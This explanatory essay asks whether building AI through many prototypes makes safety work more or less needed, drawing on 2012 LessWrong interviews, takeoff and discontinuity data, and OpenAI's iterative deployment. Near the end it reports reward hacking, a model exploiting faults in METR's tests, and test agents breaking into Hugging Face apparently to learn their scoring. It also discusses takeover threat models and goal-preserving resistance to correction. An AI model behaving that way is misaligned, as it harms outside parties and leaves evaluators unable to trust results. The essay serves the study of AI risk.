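# Does building advanced AI gradually, through many prototypes, strengthen or weaken the case for safety work?

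## The question and where it came from

Advanced AI usually means artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Developers are approaching it incrementally, by building a series of systems that are each a modest advance on the last. Each weaker system can serve as a prototype that its builders learn from before they build advanced AI. Safety work is the research, testing, engineering and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing severe harm. People who agree that development is incremental still disagree about what this means for safety work. Some expect builders to encounter the dangers early, in weak systems, and fix them along the way. Others answer that gradual development can still reach a point after which nobody can undo a mistake.

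A short exchange from January 2012 contains most of this disagreement. It took place on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, where Alexander Kruel was publishing interviews under the name XiXiDu. *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from the Icelandic AI institute IIIM, describes him as a self-proclaimed transhumanist and skeptic. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) records that Kruel emailed researchers between 2011 and 2013 and told them he was not a journalist, had no formal academic tie and was conducting an informal interview for a blog.

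The first instalment of short expert answers appeared on 8 January 2012. Three researchers answered under their own names, and eleven more appear anonymously, most of them only to decline. One of the eleven declined to estimate a date for "human level AI" because they thought it would probably never be a single identifiable event. They expected instead "a series of human level abilities", a few of which machines already had.

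A commenter thought this sounded right, and suggested that the Singularity Institute, then the main organisation warning about advanced AI, could improve its public communication by acknowledging incremental development more openly. The commenter also asked whether the institute had addressed how incremental development affects safety.

Another commenter agreed that the science of building an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) develops gradually, "with many prototypes along the way". But the commenter argued that the process has a critical threshold, when people can make a system that carries on open-ended development by itself, as long as nobody disturbs it and it has a moderate amount of computing power. Some time after that, it may become impossible to stop. In the commenter's view, if the system keeps gaining advantage without holding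 beneficial values, humanity eventually loses. The commenter compared the process to a supercritical mass of fissile material.

The reply is more careful than that image suggests, because it puts an unspecified length of time between the threshold and the loss of control. It also leaves out half of what the anonymous researcher had said. The researcher doubted that human-level AI would lead straight to superhuman AI, since a great many people, all with human-level intelligence, had worked on AI for a long time without yet producing the equivalent of one person. Neither commenter addressed this, although it bears directly on whether the threshold exists.

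### What the experts had answered

The three named experts saw little to worry about. Brandon Rohrer was a mechanical engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, Tim Finin a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Pat Hayes an AI researcher at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida. Kruel used "badly done" AI to mean an AGI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved non-dangerous.

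| Kruel's question | Rohrer | Finin | Hayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level AI? | 2032, 2052, 2072 | In 20, 100 and 200 years | Not answerable; "human-level" is not a meaningful notion |
| How probable is human extinction as a result of badly done AI? | Under 1% | 0.001 | Zero |
| How probable is it that a human-level AI modifies itself into a massively superhuman one within hours, days or five years? | Under 1% | 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.01 | Zero |
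| Is it important to make AI provably friendly before building AGI, and does the work need more money? | "No more" | "No" | "No" |
| How does awareness of the risks compare with the ideal? | High | About right | The actual risks are negligible and the perceived ones much greater |

The answers on safety work are hard to interpret because Kruel combined two questions, one about money and one about priorities. Rohrer's "No more" seems to answer the first, and Finin's "No" the second. One reader also complained that the scale for the money question looked biased, with one option below the current amount and three above it.

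Rohrer called his own answers wild guesses and Finin gave no reasons, but Hayes gave several. He wrote that nobody had ever demonstrated self-modification in any useful sense, and that a program that learns is still the same engine afterwards, just as a person who learns becomes better informed but no more intelligent. He also argued that a machine would have no ambition or feelings about people unless somebody deliberately built them in. He pictured it as an unworldly scholar who answers questions and otherwise wants to be left alone. Several commenters objected that a machine without emotions could still be dangerous if it had a wrong goal and enough power to pursue it. They pointed out that a machine whose only goal is to answer a hard question has a reason to gather more resources to think with.

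None of the three based his confidence on gradual progress. Hayes did believe that progress in AI was "slow but steady", but he said so when Kruel asked about milestones. He argued against the danger by pointing to what machines lack, and that argument would apply equally to an AI built very quickly. A reader who accepts it therefore doesn't need the argument from prototypes, which Hayes did not make.

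These three did not speak for all 37 people Kruel interviewed. According to *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, twenty of them gave full numerical forecasts of human-level AI, with median dates of 2025, 2035 and 2070 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Most respondents seem to have found human extinction implausible, but Michael Dyer thought it a foregone conclusion that humans would lose their dominance. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who hoped to build an optimal artificial scientist, rated the chance of self-modification to massive superhuman intelligence within hours or days as high "for the next few decades". Hayes had put the same chance at zero. An informal email survey of people who chose to reply cannot settle which of them was closer, but it does show that AI researchers in 2012 disagreed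 about self-improvement.

Kruel later changed his wording. In the last version that Gyrodiot reproduces, he asks about AI "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. This wording suits a series of separate abilities better than "human-level", which both Hayes and the anonymous researcher had found inadequate.

### The Singularity Institute and its argument

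Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small American charity, in 2000. It first aimed to bring about advanced AI sooner, but within a few years it turned to the dangers. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Its central claim was that human-level AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing for the institute, defined as a chain of events leading fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". The institute argued that if such systems had the wrong goals, people would have no later chance to correct them, so the theory of how to give an AI beneficial goals had to come first.

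The institute called that theory Friendly AI, and it once hoped to build such a system itself. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Activities* considers what would happen if many people came to believe that AGI was ten years away. Hundreds of well-funded programmes might start, making it much harder for a Friendly AI project to stay ahead of them. The fallback was to develop and widely share knowledge that could also help, somewhat less effectively, with systems not designed from the start to be friendly. Most safety researchers today do roughly this kind of work.

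The institute's critics were also finding its written case incomplete on points other than the commenter's question. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had received repeated requests to assess the institute and in 2012 published a critical review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded in reply that the institute had not yet addressed some of the objections in clear argumentative writing.

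The institute's worry about goals is now mostly called misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers or users intended. One reader of Kruel's interviews wrote that a machine told to keep the light on a street corner constant might come to dislike the sun. Another, who thought like an engineer, replied that a sensible designer would instead ask for light within a broad acceptable band over five years, with a rising penalty for every resource used. The machine would then stop countering a threat once no countermeasure was worth the penalty. The same reader admitted that it is hard to define "resources directed towards this goal" in terms a machine can use.

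Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People call it slow or fast depending on how long it lasts, and smooth or sudden depending on whether ability climbs in small steps or jumps. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky over whether an AI might improve itself very quickly, which the participants nicknamed "foom". The book that collects their blog posts also includes a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

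Opinion on takeoff was unsettled even among people close to the institute. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) documented, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn put the probability of a "hard" (fast and sudden) takeoff "in double digits this century". Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested in the same conversation that Google, Facebook or a similar company might, within a few years, come up with insights that changed everyone's opinion of what intelligent systems are like.

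### How developers build AI now

Large companies did end up building the leading systems, known as frontier models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which take in text and often images and produce text, code or actions on a computer. They power products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

To train such a model, a developer first runs an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. Further training rewards the model for answers that people or other models rate highly, and for solving problems whose results a computer can check. Nobody programs these abilities in directly, so the developer finds out what a new model can do largely by trying it.

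Company staff, and sometimes outside bodies, test a model by measuring its skill on standard sets of problems, trying to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming), and checking whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, among other harms. Companies often release a model in steps, first to selected customers and then to the general public. They then correct faults that users find, usually while preparing the next model. Some developers publish a model's weights (its learned numerical settings) for anyone to copy, and they cannot recall those copies.

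All this looks much more like the anonymous researcher's series of abilities than a single event. The threshold is still a concern, though, because some builders are working towards it through small steps like these. Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* sets out one such plan ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, and "ASI" is artificial superintelligence). It starts with a "hive" of cooperating AI agents. The agents add one new mechanism, such as a reasoning method, compare the altered hive with its parent under matched conditions, and tune it. They then adopt, shelve or reject the change before moving on to the next mechanism. Goertzel remarks that people successfully build complex systems this way in every other domain of engineering, and that agents are good at the tedious comparisons. Each step produces a prototype and tests it, and the goal is the capability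 that the 2012 reply singled out as dangerous.

### The question today

If advanced AI comes through many prototypes, should people do more or less safety work than if it came in a single leap? And should they do that work now, or wait until systems are closer to the ones that matter? These questions are separate from whether advanced AI is dangerous, though they matter only to people who think there is some chance that it is. The comparison is between two paths to equally powerful systems, only one of which allows practice along the way.

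Specialists also disagree about the wider picture. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarizes interviews with 17 experts on AI safety. Many held what the write-up calls "traditional" views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer found more opposition to these views than expected, and more disagreement on important questions than an outsider might infer.

One common quick answer is that "we will learn as we go". A LessWrong contributor argued that development will be gradual, with many mistakes of small impact, and that these will give people a thorough understanding of intelligence and its risks before any superhuman system can threaten their existence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson made a related argument about timing. He held that it was then the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would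 know more about the problem later and resources spent early have other uses.

The other quick answer is "it only takes one". However many prototypes come first, builders will eventually make a system that can continue its own development and that people can no longer stop. If its goals are wrong, the lessons from earlier, harmless systems will not have been enough. People who give this answer can accept everything the first group believes about gradual progress up to that system, as the commenter did in 2012.

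## Four meanings of "incremental", and which of them describe AI today

Both quick answers depend on progress being "gradual". People use that word, and "incremental" too, for at least four different claims:

- Small steps: each new system is only a little more capable than the best one before it.
- Slow pace: capability rises slowly in calendar time, so people have years to react.
- Many prototypes: builders make and test many weaker systems before they run a dangerous one.
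- Gradual spread: people and organisations take AI into use over many years.

Any of these can be true while another is false, but someone with good evidence for one can easily assume the other three.

| What holds | What fails | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Slow pace | A model improves a little every day and goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months. |
| Many prototypes | Small steps | Chemists made and tested explosives for centuries before physicists built a nuclear bomb. |
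| Small steps | Gradual spread | A developer improves an assistant a little each week in private, then switches it on for a billion phones in one night. |
| Slow pace | Many prototypes | A secret project works on one machine for thirty years and never runs a partial version. |
| Gradual spread | Slow pace | Models overtake doctors within a year, but hospitals need ten more years to approve and buy them. |
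| Many prototypes | Gradual spread | A company tests a dozen models that no outsider ever uses, then sells the thirteenth everywhere at once. |

Small steps and a slow pace are especially easy to confuse. Sammy Martin, a researcher on long-term AI risk, treats them as separate, though not entirely independent, ways of describing a takeoff. For example, land speed records rose by about 1.8 miles per hour each year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 miles per hour each year afterwards, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Yet no record came as much as ten years ahead of a straight line fitted to all the records before it.

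Prototypes that outsiders cannot use already exist. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal research in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Martin points out that a private lead can make smooth progress look sudden. If one developer is years ahead, its system could surprise everyone else even though the developer built it in small steps.

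### How AI Impacts measures a jump

Whether a step counts as small depends on what came before it. AI Impacts therefore measures a discontinuity, meaning a jump far above the earlier trend, by how many years of past progress it delivers at once. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

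AI Impacts reports only jumps of at least ten years of progress, and it classes those of at least a hundred years as large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point is a real departure from it.

Across 38 trends, it found ten events that produced a large and robust discontinuity. Nuclear weapons, for example, released so much more energy for their weight than earlier explosives that the gain equalled about 7,000 years of progress. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so a random sample would probably show fewer. Even in this sample, large robust jumps occurred on average only about once per thousand years of each trend, but twelve of the 38 trends, nearly a third, had at least one.

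Two of the case studies were about AI. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that drew many researchers into the field, didn't produce such a jump in image recognition in 2012 either, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

The answer can also depend on the curve the researcher expects. The tonnage of Royal Navy warships made eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. This matters for AI because people who expect AI to speed up its own development expect a curve of that kind.

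AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies this to general AI. It concludes that no argument AI Impacts had seen justified putting the chance of a large discontinuity above the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies, though it calls the question open.

One argument that AI Impacts rejects starts from human evolution. People are vastly more successful than other apes, although little evolutionary time separates them, so perhaps a small improvement in AI could also produce a leap. AI Impacts replies that evolution doesn't seem to have been selecting for the things people are now good at, whereas AI developers aim at useful reasoning all along. According to Martin, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano similarly argues that an AI at the chimpanzee stage would be far more useful than a chimpanzee, because its builders would have designed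 it to be useful. Martin guesses that MIRI still disagrees because it expects several abilities to be of much use only in combination, so the last one to arrive would bring a leap.

Another argument is that once a developer has one human-level system, it can quickly run many copies. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software and rarely causes a jump, because each new program replaces one that was only slightly worse and already ran on just as many machines. But this reply depends on systems spreading gradually. If the developer had kept the slightly worse predecessor to itself, the new system would replace something much weaker everywhere else.

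### The step in September 2024

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which allows the same calculation for recent models. The index combines results from many tests into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which can compare models that never took the same tests because it places test difficulty and model capability on a single scale. The units are arbitrary. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the differences between scores are meaningful.

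In the table that Epoch AI compiled in September 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) has 126.2 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130.0, a gain of about 3.0 points a year. In September 2024, twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI released o1-preview, which has 135.8. It was one of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Its 5.8-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals about 1.9 years of progress at the earlier pace. AI Impacts would subtract the twelve weeks between the releases and count a discontinuity of 1.7 years.

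Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models, so old scores shift a little. An earlier edition had GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1-preview at 135.9, which gives 3.3 points a year and a step worth 1.8 years. The choice of baseline makes a bigger difference. Epoch's line through the best non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year. A separate Epoch analysis, with data back to December 2021, found a pace of about 8 points a year before April 2024, though Epoch warns that its pre-2023 scores are very uncertain.

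| Baseline for the earlier pace | Points a year | o1-preview's step, in years of progress | After subtracting twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Best non-reasoning models, 2023 to 2025 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| All leading models before April 2024 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

GPT-4's score is uncertain too. Epoch's 90% interval for it runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the pace before o1-preview could have been above 7 points a year or close to zero.

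All of these answers are far below ten years. But ten years is a strange threshold for a technology that moves this fast. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, while the best score rose by 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. A jump of one or two years would not appear in AI Impacts' lists, but it could still leave the people who test these models badly unprepared.

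The best score then rose by another 6 points in December 2024, with the full version of o1. From then until June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new pace. Under AI Impacts' method, that pace would soon become the baseline, so continued fast growth would stop counting as a discontinuity.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight curves against four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by growth two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so it is unclear whether progress jumped or sped up gradually. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at those problems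 and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

### How a smooth index can contain sudden abilities

For its mathematics index, one of the four measures, Epoch estimates a model's chance of answering a question correctly with the formula

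$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a = 3, a model one unit below the question's difficulty answers correctly about 5% of the time, and a model one unit above it about 95% of the time. As ability rises steadily, the score on this question stays near zero, then climbs steeply, then levels off near the top. On a test with many questions whose difficulties are spread evenly along the scale, the scores on a few questions are climbing steeply at any moment, so the total score rises at an almost constant rate.

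Scores on a single test can rise sharply, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5% around its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard setup. At 14 or 15 points a year, the ECI would rise by about 7 points over those six months, roughly a third of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Someone watching only the index would have had little reason to expect such a sharp rise on ARC-AGI-3.

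Long tasks make the effect stronger. Suppose a task has twenty steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%.

In 2022 and 2023 researchers argued over "emergent abilities", which seem to be missing from smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. The dispute was largely about whether the models really improve abruptly or the scoring only makes it look that way. On the twenty-step task, for example, scores jump if only complete answers count but rise steadily if each correct step counts. The faster growth that Epoch later found with reasoning models is harder to attribute to scoring, because Epoch's mathematics index already allows for the S-shaped curve and still shows the acceleration.

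Both ways of marking are useful for safety. Counting correct steps can warn testers early that an ability is developing. But if the task is a cyberattack, the model harms the victim only once it completes all twenty steps, so the change can be sudden for the victim.

### Readings from late 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says the original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. This growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but each doubling adds more hours of work than the one before.

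In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities still grew exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgment. METR staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported these results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Cheating is one reason they are harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tried on the same setup, and its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

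Results from real work are also uneven. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that required writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's figures that the length of real tasks its agents can reliably finish grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. He disputes the level and pace of progress on real work, but gives no reason to think it comes in leaps.

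Whether the pace is still rising depends on whose models you count. OpenAI puts its progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on an internal version of the ECI, a little above Epoch's figure of 14. Anthropic seems to have sped up more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company's scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI's help with research explains most of the speedup.

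That number is uncertain. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny, an AI news site, adds in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that other reasonable analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer.

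The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a person who looks only at Anthropic's public models in the same data could see one step up, at the Mythos model, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. So outsiders and insiders can disagree about whether progress is smooth because they are looking at different lists of models.

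### Which of the four claims hold

The description "small steps" fits the overall frontier well since early 2025, but fits the last months of 2024 less well. It does not fit individual abilities, which can go from almost nothing to fairly good within two or three releases. The smooth index is therefore no reassurance about a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks.

The claim that progress is slow is false for the tasks these measures cover, mostly programming, mathematics and other work a computer can check. It is more defensible for judgment and messy real-world work, where the evidence is thinner. Today's pace is also no basis for estimating how long a takeoff would last, since no system has yet gone through one.

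Of the four meanings, "many prototypes" is the best supported. Epoch lists thirteen record-setting reasoning models in the 21 months to June 2026, along with many weaker ones, and developers have more that they never release. Nobody can know in advance how many more will come before a system that could cause irreversible harm. Outside researchers can study fewer of these models than the companies can, and often later.

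Gradual spread is the hardest to judge because it depends so much on who is using the AI. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that there are limits on how fast AI can spread through society, which is plausible for hospitals, courts and most ordinary firms. But it is already wrong inside the leading companies. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents cost about $2,400 a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September, and by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

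## The argument that prototypes make advanced AI safer

Companies do build many prototypes, but that alone does not show that the stronger systems will be safe. For that, a person needs four premises:

1. Dangerous tendencies appear first in weaker systems.
2. The failures they cause there are survivable, meaning that people can recover and try again.
3. People notice the failures and correct them.
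4. The corrections carry over to stronger systems.

If any one of these premises fails for a particular danger, the prototypes give no protection against it. If each premise holds for 90% of dangers, independently of the others, all four hold for only about 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which leaves about a third of dangers unprotected against. The premises probably aren't independent, since a fault that is easy to notice is often easy to fix as well. Still, the argument can be no stronger than its weakest premise. This section examines the first two premises, and the following sections examine the other two.

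### Teaching a young AGI, or building tools first

An early version came from Ben Goertzel, chairman of the AGI company Novamente, who was developing a general AI called OpenCog. In a 2010 blog post, he argued against what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness is almost certain to kill all humans. He stood by the post in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, a written debate with Muehlhauser in early 2012.

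Goertzel says people from the institute justified the idea by arguing that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that nobody proposes to build a random mind. He would give the system friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it in a caring way and bring it into society. OpenCog was about half implemented, and he expected it to start out as an "idiot savant childlike mind" that people would have to educate. In this version of the argument, the prototype is the AGI itself at an early age, when its teachers can still correct it.

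Muehlhauser's main objection, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, was that a system with almost any goal has a reason to protect that goal, and that a superhuman one could find ways around rules its builders had hard-wired. If he is right, the teaching has to succeed before the system becomes able to resist it. Goertzel doubted that real systems hold on to their goals so firmly. He thought an intelligent system in close contact with the world would drift away from a stupid goal, such as reshaping every molecule into Mickey Mouse. This is a problem for his own plan, because such a system might also drift away from the kind goals its teachers gave it.

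Neither man claimed to have a proof. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the institute had never published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea, at least not to his satisfaction. Goertzel had a strong intuition that a properly raised OpenCog would turn out benevolent, but he admitted that he could rationally defend only the claim that it might. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This helps explain why builders usually get to go ahead, but it isn't evidence that raising OpenCog properly would make it benevolent.

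One reader of the exchange had expected AI to be like the Y2K bug, a danger so obvious that any group competent enough to do critical work would fix it in time. The reader lost that confidence after the interviews, because even AI researchers seemed to the reader to assume that wrong goals would lead to good behaviour. Another reader objected that Goertzel had not claimed this.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, argued from a distrust of untested theory. He asked readers to attribute his arguments to him rather than GiveWell. He imagined that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the institute's formal argument that its AGI was friendly, and that the institute then switched the AGI on. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually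 fail without feedback loops. So he agreed with the institute that a very powerful agent would be extremely dangerous, but disagreed about how to prepare for one.

Karnofsky wanted people to build tools before agents. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. He thought even an AGI could run as a tool, and that people could use it to run experiments on any goal they planned to give an agent. They could also hand over autonomy gradually. For example, they might let the AI skip one step of human review in collecting data, but only after that step had clearly been working as intended.

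Yudkowsky had already answered a similar proposal by arguing that an AI needs goals even to answer questions, because it has to decide how to think and what to find out. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that ordinary software calculates very well without pursuing goals.

The order of events since then partly supports Karnofsky, because chatbots that answer questions came before agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. But he hoped people would use the tools to learn how to make agents safe before building any, and companies instead built agents as their next product. Karnofsky had considered that people might rush to build agents to gain power over rivals. He thought they would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the right response was security measures to stop them. He did not foresee that building agents would become standard practice.

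### Advanced AI as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) developed the idea of bounded systems much further. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. AI development is also a set of tasks, which AI services can gradually take over. Progress in AI could then speed up further progress without any single system rewriting its own code.

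Drexler gives two reasons to expect useful prototypes. Highly capable services would come before agents with open-ended goals, so people would already have "broad, safety-relevant experience" when such agents became possible. And developers can test a stable, single-purpose product at length before anyone uses it. Drexler also expected that security services built in this way could later contain a dangerous agent.

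He still saw reason for concern. He wrote that if AI automates AI research, capabilities may advance surprisingly fast, which makes ordinary risks such as criminal use more urgent and extreme risks more credible.

AI development has only partly matched this picture. Developers usually train one general model and adapt it to many tasks, so thousands of services can depend on the same model. People gain experience from these services, but a fault in the model can affect all of them at once. A general model is also harder to test than Drexler's single-purpose products, because nobody can list in advance everything that users will ask it to do.

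### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI adopted the argument from prototypes as company policy. In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company said it used to expect AGI to arrive in one discontinuous moment, and that it initially withheld GPT-2 as practice for that moment. It now sees the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

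OpenAI calls its method iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems to learn from their use before releasing stronger ones. The company says this teaches its own researchers, gives society time to adapt, and lets people use the technology. No single release then has to be perfect, as long as the company can correct its faults in the next one. OpenAI wrote that, on this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

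The early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, shows what developers can learn from releasing a system. It began to behave bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to chat with it for more than a few turns. Ordinary users exposed the fault quickly, and the harm was small.

OpenAI does not claim that this will work for every system. It describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable even given its benefits, the company might test it in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only things the AI had made. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, and that the company would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. OpenAI's *Hello World* sets the firmest limit, saying that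 nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them".

The dispute is mostly about how the company behaves before it reaches that limit. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that in its 2025 statement OpenAI subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of an immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Such a rule would be hard to combine with learning from prototypes, because the evidence about a new kind of danger is weakest when the danger first appears. But OpenAI also gives the opposite advice in the statement, that the best time to act is before a risk has fully developed, and that researchers should look for deception and similar behaviour in secure tests even when nobody has seen it in the real world.

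*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's text, in which preparing for a sudden AGI leads people to treat current systems with caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". The current version says "outsized caution" and presents it as a source of safety lessons. The new wording is more favorable to the people who were cautious about GPT-2, but it still treats such caution as sensible only if progress is discontinuous.

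MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which represents its author's views and not the whole institute's, objects that OpenAI may be confusing "continuous" progress with slow progress. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and expects this transformation to start within a few years. The MIRI author reads this as predicting centuries of change within a few years, which slightly overstates OpenAI's claim because the company dated only the start. The objection is still sound, because a series of systems is useful for safety only if people have time to learn from one before they build the next. OpenAI's change of mind about discontinuity does not establish that they will have that time.

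### Slow adoption and resilience

Others place less weight on what builders learn and more on how cautiously everyone else behaves. They see AI as a normal technology, like electricity. They think most harm comes from use, which spreads over decades because organisations won't let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will switch it off and have it redesigned rather than put it in charge of a factory.

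Self-driving cars are an example. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which helped improve the next cars. But the process took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how much testing could expand in each round.

People who hold this view expect some failures to get through, so they also want society to become more resilient. Email filters, financial controls and better-protected infrastructure can limit the damage whether a criminal, an accident or a misaligned AI causes it. This gives their version of the argument an advantage over the others, because these defences may work even against a fault that nobody saw in a prototype.

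The argument is weakest inside AI companies, where adoption has been fast. An AI still in development can also do harm without the approval of a cautious hospital or bank.

### What weak systems have revealed

The premise that dangerous tendencies appear first in weaker systems is trivially true if "weaker" only means weaker than the systems that come later. If it means weak enough to do little damage, the premise has held for some old worries but not for others.

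The argument holds best for the worry that an AI would pursue its goal as stated rather than as intended. An AI player in a boat-racing game, where nobody was in danger, learned to circle endlessly and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in June 2026 when it exploited faults in METR's tests. A month later, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded that they apparently did this to find out how the test was scored.

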